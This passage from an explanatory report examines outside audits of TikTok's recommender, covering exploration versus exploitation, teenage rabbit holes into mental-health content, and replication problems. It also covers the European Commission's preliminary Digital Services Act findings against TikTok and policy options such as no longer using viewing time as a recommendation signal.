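In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure exploration from outside. They started with histories donated by 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million video views, then labelled the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 users with at least 1,000 recommendations.

The labels rely mostly on hashtags. The researchers removed generic ones such as #fyp, which creators add to almost anything, and grouped those with similar meanings. A video counted as exploitation if it met at least one of these conditions:

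- It had the same creator as any of the previous 50 videos.
- It shared a hashtag or a creator with one of those 50 that the user had liked.
- It shared a hashtag or a creator with one of those 50 that the user had watched to the end.
- It shared a hashtag with any earlier video that the user had saved as a favourite.
- It shared a hashtag with any earlier video from a creator the user followed.

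Everything else counted as exploration.

Some videos will count as exploitation by coincidence. To estimate how many, Vombatkere and colleagues swapped videos between users at random, so that any remaining link was accidental. About 20% of the videos still counted as exploitation, compared with 31% for five automated accounts that mostly watched, skipped, liked and followed at random, and a little over 50% for real users. The researchers conclude that TikTok exploits users' interests in 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 videos it shows them, which leaves 50% to 70% for exploration.

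The 30% comes from subtracting the whole 20%, which is slightly too much, because coincidences matter only among the videos that TikTok did not personalize. If x is the personalized share, then:

x + 0.2 × (1 − x) = 0.5

This gives an x of about 38%, assuming the rule catches every personalized video. It probably doesn't, and the researchers say their figure may be a lower bound. A creator may have left out useful hashtags, or the user may have liked a similar video 60 videos ago instead of 50. The 50% to 70% is therefore the share of videos with no visible link to what the user did before. It is far higher than the exploration shares in Google's tests, but those counted only recommendations the system deliberately set aside for exploration.

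As a check, the researchers inserted each video into other people's histories and applied the rule again. Videos labelled as exploitation kept that label in only 17% of the other histories, which the researchers take as evidence that TikTok had targeted those videos at the original users. But randomly swapped videos got the label about 20% of the time, so 17% is roughly the rate to expect for any video.

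To find out which actions matter most, they compared 40 users with very personalized feeds and 40 with the least personalized:

| | Least personalized | Most personalized |
|---|---|---|
| Videos labelled as exploitation | 31% | 74% |
| Videos the user liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from creators the user followed | 2% | 30% |
| Average share of each video watched | 84% | 93% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% |

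Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that following and liking have a high impact and watching a medium one. The difference in skipping could be chance.

This ranking is the weakest part of the audit, because likes and follows also help determine the label. Someone who likes 14% of videos has about seven liked videos among the last 50, while someone who likes 3% has one or two. If two unrelated videos share a hashtag 2% of the time, a new video has a 13% chance of matching a liked one by accident for the first person, but only about a 3% chance for the second. People who like more videos would therefore appear to have more personalized feeds even if TikTok ignored likes.

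### What teenage accounts receive

The best-known audits of harmful streams are by the human rights organisation Amnesty International. Its researchers ran 40 automated TikTok accounts for *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), all registered as 13-year-olds, half in the US and half in Kenya. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the end, leaving 31 to analyse. Each account ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. The accounts watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a list, and never liked, searched for or followed anything.

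In the US, mental health videos peaked at 40% to 55% of the feed between the fifth and eighth days for accounts that rewatched only videos on that topic, and stayed below 10% for accounts with wider interests. Reviewers also rated a sample of 540 videos, and the share they considered potentially harmful rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth. This category was broad enough to include videos of people describing their own depression without romanticizing it, which Amnesty considers potentially harmful when they fill a feed.

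One group of accounts rewatched videos about mental health as well as comedy, travel and other everyday subjects, and no rabbit hole formed. This suggests that other interests can keep one topic from taking over, which is an argument for user exploration. But the everyday list had 480 terms and the mental-health list only 150, so most of the rewatching probably went to everyday subjects. Someone who divides their attention evenly between the two might get a different result.

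Another group of accounts switched halfway through to rewatching only videos with the most worrying terms. Few recommendations contained those terms, so the US accounts had little to rewatch, and the mental-health content in their feeds declined. The supply of that content seems to have depended on continued viewing, as in the calculation in the earlier section on rabbit holes.

Results also varied between accounts given the same instructions. In one US group of five, four accounts had days when more than 60% of their videos were about mental health, while the fifth stayed below 45%. The first peak came after 500 to 600 videos for some accounts and 1,500 to 2,000 for others. Amnesty acknowledges that the sample was too small for statistical tests.

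The follow-up in France, Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), began with three accounts registered as 13-year-olds, which a researcher operated by hand for three to four hours each. Each account received a sad video within five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. The researcher then watched each video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest. After 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds were almost entirely about mental health. Two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did within three hours. Piotr Sapiezynski, who helped analyse the tests, told Northeastern University that the sad videos had only been watched, not liked or shared.

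Amnesty then copied parts of one account's viewing history onto new automated accounts. It used histories of five lengths, with two accounts for each, and added baseline accounts that watched only harmless videos. The researchers collected at least 201 recommendations per account without reacting to any of them, so the measurement could not influence later recommendations. When sad videos the account had watched made up 4.9% of its history, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad. At 7.6%, 16% were. The response to videos about self-harm was weaker.

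Amnesty's claim that TikTok multiplied the sad content depends on counting videos instead of minutes. Suppose an account watches five half-minute videos twice and skips 95 others after two seconds each. The five make up 5% of the videos but 61% of the viewing time, so 13% would be a restrained response. The real account also rewatched other mental-health videos, which would lower the 61%. The tests are strong evidence that watching more sad videos leads to more recommendations of them, and weaker evidence that TikTok exaggerates the viewer's interest.

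Dittmer (2026) reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and pointed to its rules and user tools. The European Commission's preliminary findings, covered in the next section, are similar to Amnesty's.

### Accounts that show almost no interest

Amnesty's accounts showed what happens after a user responds to a topic. A newer audit, Saffari and Pierri's *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), comes closer to measuring what a feed shows before the platform has much data about the user. It collected 36,971 videos from 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with three accounts per country for each of four ages (13, 16, 19 and 40). The accounts waited only half a second to a second between scrolls, which gave TikTok little evidence of preferences, so much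 of what they received was probably exploration, or popular material that TikTok shows to nearly everyone.

A language model that can process images rated a sample of the videos. During ordinary scrolling, it classed 24.5% of videos shown to 13-year-olds in France as harmful, 27.9% in Italy and 23.7% in Sweden. The highest figure was 48.6%, for 19-year-olds in Italy. Sexually suggestive content was the most common type in every group. In Italy and Sweden, 13-year-olds saw less of the content that TikTok restricts to adults than 40-year-olds did, but younger accounts did not see less of the content it bans for everyone. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) also reports minimal differences between adult and youth accounts, based on preliminary results from more than 7,000 videos.

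Saffari and Pierri then had the accounts search for words related to harmful topics. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, but when the accounts went back to scrolling, the share of harmful content in their feeds returned to within a few percentage points of its earlier level. Searching alone therefore did little to change the feed. This doesn't contradict Amnesty's findings, since Amnesty's accounts also rewatched the harmful content they found.

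The percentages depend heavily on the language model. Before using it, the researchers compared its ratings of 300 videos with those of native speakers, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model scored 0.42. If the model and the people each called 40% of videos harmful, they would agree on 52% by chance, and a score of 0.42 would mean they agreed on about 72%.

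Errors on this scale can change the conclusions. When Saffari and Pierri corrected for the model's mistakes in each country, the estimate for 40-year-olds in France rose from no more than 32% to about 49%, overtaking Italy. Italy still led at the younger ages. The provider's safety filter also blocked ratings for about 1% of the videos, mostly explicit ones as far as the researchers could tell, so the audit undercounts some of the worst material. The ratings cost only about $50, so repeating the audit regularly is affordable.

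### Studies that found weaker effects

Amnesty's design leaves open what a person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to answer that for political videos. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users from a large panel of Americans, including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each user, they ran four automated accounts:

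1. All four watched the same 60 videos from the user's history, so that YouTube would infer the same interests.
2. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real user had chosen.
3. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, one picked from that list at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the user. The difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 videos, far-right suggestions had nearly disappeared from the list beside the video, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

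The researchers conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch. That is a reasonable reading of their data, but the users made their original choices on YouTube, so the preferences they measured already include some influence from the recommender. The results also apply only after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce such content, and the histories came only from desktop computers.

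Liu and colleagues' experiments on partisan videos, described in the section on rabbit holes, measured attitudes instead of viewing. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their opinions, so the null result is mainly evidence against sudden persuasion.

### Why the results differ

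Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions:

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International (2023) | Accounts with other interests | Share of mental-health videos | About 10 hours over ten days |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | What the real user chose | Partisanship of videos watched | 120 videos |
| Liu and colleagues | Less partisan recommendations | Political attitudes | 23 minutes on average |
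| The re-ranking experiment on X | Feeds with more or less hostility | Feelings towards the other party | Ten days |

The first two results could both be true of the same feed. Suppose a person choosing for themselves would pick videos about despair 60% of the time, and such videos make up 44% of their feed. The feed is more moderate than the person's own choices, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues found for politics. But it has far more videos about despair than the feeds of people with wider interests, as Amnesty found.

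The two platforms also give users different choices. A YouTube viewer can pick from a list or search for something else, so researchers can compare choices with recommendations. On TikTok's main feed, the next video just plays, so researchers have no separate record of what the user would have chosen.

The type of content matters too. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that experiments that only change exposure to different ideologies often have little effect, while those that target hostility have a measurable one. If emotional content influences people more than political arguments do, the null results on partisan videos are weak evidence of how videos about despair or dieting affect viewers.

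Amnesty's most affected accounts had an unusually narrow focus, so they show what the feed can do to someone with one interest, but not how many people have that experience. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used real histories, a more realistic starting point, but an average over users could hide a small group whom the recommender pushes towards worse material. Neither study measured whether anyone came to harm.

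### What happens when researchers repeat an audit

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025) tried in January and February 2025 to reproduce earlier audits, including the one by Vombatkere and colleagues. The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team's published code was incomplete, the other's was unavailable, and TikTok's website had changed.

One audit used pairs of automated accounts, in which one account performed an action, such as liking certain videos, and the other served as a control. Each account was meant to see 250 videos in each of four sessions. Watching was the strongest signal, ahead of following and liking, whereas earlier studies had ranked following first. Playing a video twice had hardly more effect than playing it once, but playing it four times had a strong effect.

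TikTok may have changed its algorithm in the meantime, but the researchers found a problem that could explain part of the difference. The data they requested from TikTok for their accounts included almost complete watch histories but lacked most of the likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. The recommender may therefore never have received those actions. Vombatkere and colleagues' automated accounts also used the website, so they may have had the same problem, though this wouldn't affect the data from real users.

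The missing likes also weaken the researchers' main evidence about exploration. For accounts that liked videos on certain subjects, the share of videos on those subjects fell until roughly the thousandth video and then rose sharply. Mosnar and colleagues interpret this as TikTok first exploring and then exploiting. If the likes never reached the recommender, something else caused the pattern. The researchers also acknowledge that this comparison may be biased.

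The choice of measure can reverse an audit's conclusion. One way to detect personalization is to check whether the videos in a feed become less popular over time, because a personalized feed should contain more niche material. When accounts watched randomly chosen videos for longer, popularity fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for the controls, which suggests no personalization. But watching for longer had the strongest effect of any action on a measure based on hashtags.

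Agreement between audits can also mislead. Mosnar and colleagues found that about 36% of videos matched their accounts' interests, which they compare with the 30% to 50% in the earlier audit. But their list of interests included "fun", "love" and "food", which would match many videos by chance. They also counted partial matches so that "cat" would match "cutecat", but then "cat" would also match "education". The two percentages measure different things, and their similarity may be a coincidence.

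Platforms also try to remove automated accounts. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up. Platforms may treat the accounts that survive differently from ordinary ones. Creating automated accounts usually breaks a platform's terms of service, though Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act permits it for research on systemic risks.

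They recommend audits that run continuously, cover several platforms and imitate people more closely. It would also help to record every recommended video and rerun the old measure alongside any new one. Otherwise, if the results change, nobody can tell whether the cause is TikTok's algorithm, its videos or the researchers' method.

### A checklist for claims about exploration

1. **What does the audit call exploration?** A new topic, a new creator and an uncertain prediction are different things, and only the platform's records can show the last.
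2. **How often would the rule find a match by chance?** Without a baseline such as the 20% from swapped videos, a percentage means little.
3. **Does the same action appear in both the label and the explanation?** If likes help define exploitation, people who like more videos will seem to get more of it.
4. **Did the platform register what the accounts did?** Researchers can check by requesting the accounts' data.
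5. **What is the comparison?** Accounts with other interests, the user's own choices and the share of viewing time can all give different answers.
6. **Who labelled the videos, and how often did they disagree?** The conclusion should survive a correction for their mistakes.
7. **How many accounts finished, and when?** A few surviving accounts from two years ago are weak evidence about today's feed.
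8. **Did anyone ask real users?** Knowing that 60% of a feed is unfamiliar doesn't tell anyone whether people were glad to see it.

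## What regulators have found and asked for

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can make TikTok change its feed, whereas outside auditors can only describe it. On 6 November 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings that the feed leads people into rabbit holes, which are runs of recommendations that narrow onto one theme because the user responded to it. One of the changes it wants would make it harder for TikTok to learn what people think of unfamiliar videos, and another would probably require TikTok to show more unfamiliar videos.

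### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has had this status since 25 April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026).

Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to affect those risks critically. Chapman and Steinberg list four areas the assessment must cover: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; and public health and minors, including mental wellbeing. The platform must also consider how its recommender's design influences these risks. An exploration policy is part of that design, so the assessment should cover how the system picks unfamiliar items and what it does after someone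 watches one.

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the platform has identified. Possible measures include changes to the recommender and to default settings. Because the measures must be effective, a platform can't comply just by listing its safeguards.

Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The platform may keep the personalized version as the default. A feed without profiling can't lead someone down a rabbit hole based on their viewing, but it also can't help them find new interests. Item exploration can continue, because a platform doesn't need profiles to show a new video to randomly chosen people. Someone whose feed has filled with dieting videos can escape them by switching to the version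 without profiling, but they lose personalized suggestions on every other subject.

### The findings against TikTok

The Commission opened its proceedings on 19 February 2024, according to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. The November findings were the third set against TikTok in 2026. The first, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender, and the second, in July, concerned minors' accounts. Martin reports that officials told journalists the November case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender.

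Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, which one official called the "least harmful" kind. TikTok therefore can't answer the case by removing more videos. The Commission is concerned about the effects of showing people hundreds of permitted videos on the same theme in a row. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) lists possible effects including sadness, anxiety, body dissatisfaction and the worsening of existing eating disorders.

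Officials said they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They did not need the exact algorithm, and they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The secrecy is sensible, but it makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge, though TikTok has the right to examine it. For example, the 20,000 videos could come from 40 accounts with 500 videos each or from 400 accounts with 50 each, and 50 videos would hardly be enough for one topic to dominate a feed.

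The Commission reached two preliminary conclusions. Under Article 34, TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender might lead people into rabbit holes, although it had identified some of the problems itself. Under Article 35, its safeguards were not effective enough:

| Safeguard | The Commission's preliminary view |
|---|---|
| Dispersion | Doesn't sufficiently reduce how often similar content appears |
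| Refreshing the feed | Helps only briefly |
| "Not interested" | Stops working after a while, because viewing time takes priority over the user's choice |

The last of these seems to conflict with the cloned-account tests in the section on user control, where the button had more effect than viewing time. But those accounts pressed it every time, and the topic sometimes returned once they stopped, which fits the Commission's view that the effect wears off. The tests also didn't cover body image or sadness, so they don't show whether the button works as well for the videos in the Commission's case.

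The Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed and gives four examples of what it has in mind:

- rely more on preferences that users state explicitly
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make the controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the Commission does not explain what the tests should involve, and suggests an independent audit with published results.

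### TikTok's answer and the next steps

TikTok rejects the findings. Dittmer reports that a spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how the platform is built. The spokesperson also said TikTok gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

TikTok can now reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie puts the maximum at about €10 billion, based on the turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but this estimate is rough because ByteDance doesn't publish its turnover. The Commission could also order interim measures if users are at risk of serious harm.

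As of mid-November, TikTok had not yet formally responded. Cases like this can also end without a fine. According to Bot Mutiny, an earlier part of the same proceedings, on advertising, closed in December 2025 when TikTok made binding commitments. The Commission has been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024 but has not yet published findings on them.

### Counting users of a tool instead of its effects

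TikTok's risk assessment for 2025 shows why the Commission might doubt the company's safeguards. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company treats "Concentrated Content", its term for repeated videos on one theme. TikTok rates the risk as likely and its severity as medium-high, and says that its safeguards lower the overall risk from medium-high to medium.

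But these ratings cover a whole category, which also includes spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and, for minors, dangerous challenges. A reader can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, comes from dispersion. TikTok also doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

The evidence for the lower rating includes TikTok's removal of 20,766 videos on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 on dangerous activities after users reported them between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos TikTok does not remove, so these totals don't show whether someone still gets five videos in a row on the same theme.

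TikTok reports only how many people use its keyword filters. The figure mentioned earlier, about 2.6 million, is about 1.6% of the 169 million EU users that TikTok gives in *Digital Services Act* (2025). But even 50% would not show that the filters work. Suppose each person who sets a filter would otherwise see ten videos a day on the unwanted subject. If the filter catches nine of them, it prevents about 24 million unwanted views a day across all users. If it catches only one, it prevents 2.6 million. TikTok would report the same number of users in both cases.

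Reviewers could easily measure how well the filters work by sampling people who have set one and counting how many videos on that subject still get through. To measure the effect of dispersion, TikTok could randomly give some users stricter spacing than the present rule requires and compare the longest runs of similar videos in each group. Neither test would take a protection away from anyone, unlike those described in the section on testing.

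TikTok does measure effects on time spent. According to Chapman and Steinberg, documents from US lawsuits show that its leaders initially required new screen-time tools to reduce use by no more than 5%. This evidence is one-sided, since most of the documents released so far support the plaintiffs' arguments. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that in February the Commission also found fault with the screen-time tools, calling them "easy to dismiss", and said that parental controls demand extra time and skill from parents.

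### How slowly a feed learns without viewing time

Of the four changes, ending the use of viewing time as a signal would affect exploration most, because explicit signals are much rarer. To estimate within ten percentage points what share of viewers a new video satisfies, a platform needs about 96 responses. The table shows how many people would have to see the video to produce that many. The second row uses the response rate of Kuaishou's survey, from the section on welfare.

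| Source of evidence | Responses per 10,000 views | Views needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people finish the video | 10,000 | 96 |
| Survey at Kuaishou's rate | Less than 1 | More than 960,000 |
| Survey after one exploratory view in five, with 2% answering | 40 | 24,000 |

Even the more intensive survey would get only two answers from a first audience of 500. The platform could widen the first audience to 24,000, but then 48 times as many people would see any harmful video the classifier had missed. It could instead pool the answers for about 50 similar videos and keep each audience at 500. The platform could then learn whether people like beginners' astronomy, for example, but not which of the 50 videos is the good one, so pooling suits user exploration better than item exploration. New creators would lose the most, because the platform would have little basis for telling their best videos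 from the rest.

A system that relied on explicit responses instead of viewing time would also learn more slowly about each user. Someone who watches 200 videos a day with an exploration share of 2% sees four exploratory videos a day. If they respond explicitly to one in 100 of those, the system waits 25 days on average for a single response. If it used viewing time, it would have four measurements on the first day.

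But faster learning doesn't help if the system learns the wrong thing. In the running example, a system that follows viewing time learns within days to show more dieting and less astronomy. If it ignored viewing time, both topics would stay near their starting shares until the user expressed a preference. At 2% of the feed, the user would see 15 dieting videos over 15 sessions of 50 videos each, compared with about 190 when the system follows viewing time.

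Amnesty's automated accounts in the US and Kenya show the possible benefit of ignoring viewing time. They never liked, searched for or followed anything, so without viewing time a recommender would have had almost no data for leading them into a rabbit hole. But real teenagers do use the like button, and the Commission describes likes as part of the problem. If TikTok dropped viewing time and gave likes and comments more weight, it could still lead a teenager who likes sad videos into a stream of them. It might also favour videos that provoke arguments, because those attract comments.

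### What counts as using viewing time

The Commission's request could mean several different things, and the choice between them matters for exploration.

The narrowest version would stop the recommender from maximizing viewing time but let it use viewing time to predict something else. Meta's model for predicting survey answers works roughly this way, because it takes predictions of engagement as inputs. This would help with the shortage of explicit signals, since a platform could learn from a few thousand survey answers how viewing relates to satisfaction and apply that to every view. But the model might learn that long viewing usually means satisfaction and apply the same rule to dieting videos, where it may be false. TikTok would then, in effect, be recommending those videos for their viewing time again. A regulator could check for this by running separate surveys on sensitive topics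 and comparing the answers with the model's predictions.

A complete ban on using viewing time would close that loophole, but it would also stop people from rejecting videos by skipping them, because a skip is recorded as a short viewing time. Most people reject unwanted videos this way, and in the cloned-account tests, skipping alone roughly halved the share of cooking videos. If the system had to ignore skips, someone upset by a dieting video would have to find and press a button every time, which few people do.

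A better rule for sensitive topics would let quick skips reduce how often a topic is recommended, but not let long viewing increase it. The user in the example could then get rid of dieting videos by swiping, and would get more only by asking. For most other topics, viewing time could keep a small role alongside surveys. This is less than the Commission seems to want, and someone would have to maintain a list of sensitive topics. But a complete ban would also make cooking and football videos harder to recommend, even though the problem mostly concerns other subjects.

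New accounts need a separate solution. Dittmer writes that TikTok takes pride in tailoring a feed to each new user within minutes. That is hardly possible if it must wait for people to press buttons. It could ask people to choose some topics when they sign up, and otherwise rely on the safe starting selection suggested earlier. The first few days would probably be duller, but that seems acceptable if it stops TikTok from learning a 13-year-old's insecurities in an hour.

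### Less repetition means more unfamiliar videos

TikTok also has to fill the places it takes from a dominant topic. In the running example, dieting reaches 76% of the feed by the fifteenth session, or 38 videos out of 50. A 10% cap leaves five dieting videos and frees 33 places. For someone with several known interests, TikTok could fill these with comedy and football without exploring. For someone whose recent history is mostly about dieting, TikTok has little evidence of what else they like, so it has to explore.

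Filling all 33 places with unfamiliar videos would make two-thirds of the feed exploratory, slightly above the level at which people in an earlier study began to notice worse quality. Suppose TikTok instead fills 17 places with unfamiliar videos and 16 with comedy. If one unfamiliar video in 9,900 is harmful, as in the screening example, a person with one session a day would see a harmful one about every 19 months. With only one unfamiliar video per session, they would see one about every 27 years.

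That is a real increase in risk, but the alternative is much worse. The table applies the invented welfare values from earlier sections to someone recovering from an eating disorder:

| What fills the 33 places | Total welfare per session |
|---|---|
| Dieting videos | −26.4 |
| 17 videos from the ordinary exploration pool, 16 comedy | +0.1 |
| 17 videos from a screened pool, 16 comedy | +7.8 |

Recommendations from the ordinary pool do a vulnerable person almost no good on balance, because that person is more likely to be harmed by them. A regulator that demands less repetition should therefore also ask what will replace the repeated content and who has checked it. Otherwise a platform could reduce the harm from repetition by showing the same vulnerable people its least-tested uploads.

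If the platform also stopped using viewing time, it would have less information for choosing the replacements. This is another reason to survey people mainly about exploratory videos, where each answer is most useful.

### Rules for children's feeds

In September 2026 the Commission proposed writing part of this approach into law. Its KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision, and Martin quotes the Commission calling the case a "scene setter" for the Act. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

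The word "solely" could make the rule very weak. A platform that gave a token weight to stated wishes would no longer rely solely on engagement, but dieting could still rank first, as in the example in the section on user control. No weight would change the ranking for a child who never states a preference. To help these children, the rule would also have to require other evidence, such as surveys of similar children or reviewers' ratings.

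In the United States, TikTok's settlement with Alabama also covers teenagers. Alabama was among the states that had accused TikTok of designing its app to promote compulsive use. Commission officials said the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case. They have an interest in saying so, but they made a similar distinction between the November findings and issues such as notifications and endless scrolling. A teenager who gets fewer notifications may open the app less often but still see the same stream of videos.

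Dittmer argues that the DSA's great weakness is slow enforcement. Platforms write their own risk assessments, and regulators then have to prove that these fall short without having first set clear standards. Dittmer proposes binding design standards and would make companies prove that they comply. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings, and it might have been faster if such standards had existed in 2024.

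Lawmakers could write such a standard as a rule about design, such as a ban on using viewing time to recommend videos, or as a limit on results, such as a weekly cap on the body-image videos shown to a child. A design rule is easier to check, but it applies equally to videos about astronomy and dieting, and a platform can comply while producing the same feed by other means. A limit on results restricts repetition directly and leaves engineers free to choose how to explore. But regulators would have to define the topics and know which users are children, and platforms would dispute both. Regulators would also have to measure the results regularly, which the Commission has already asked TikTok to do.
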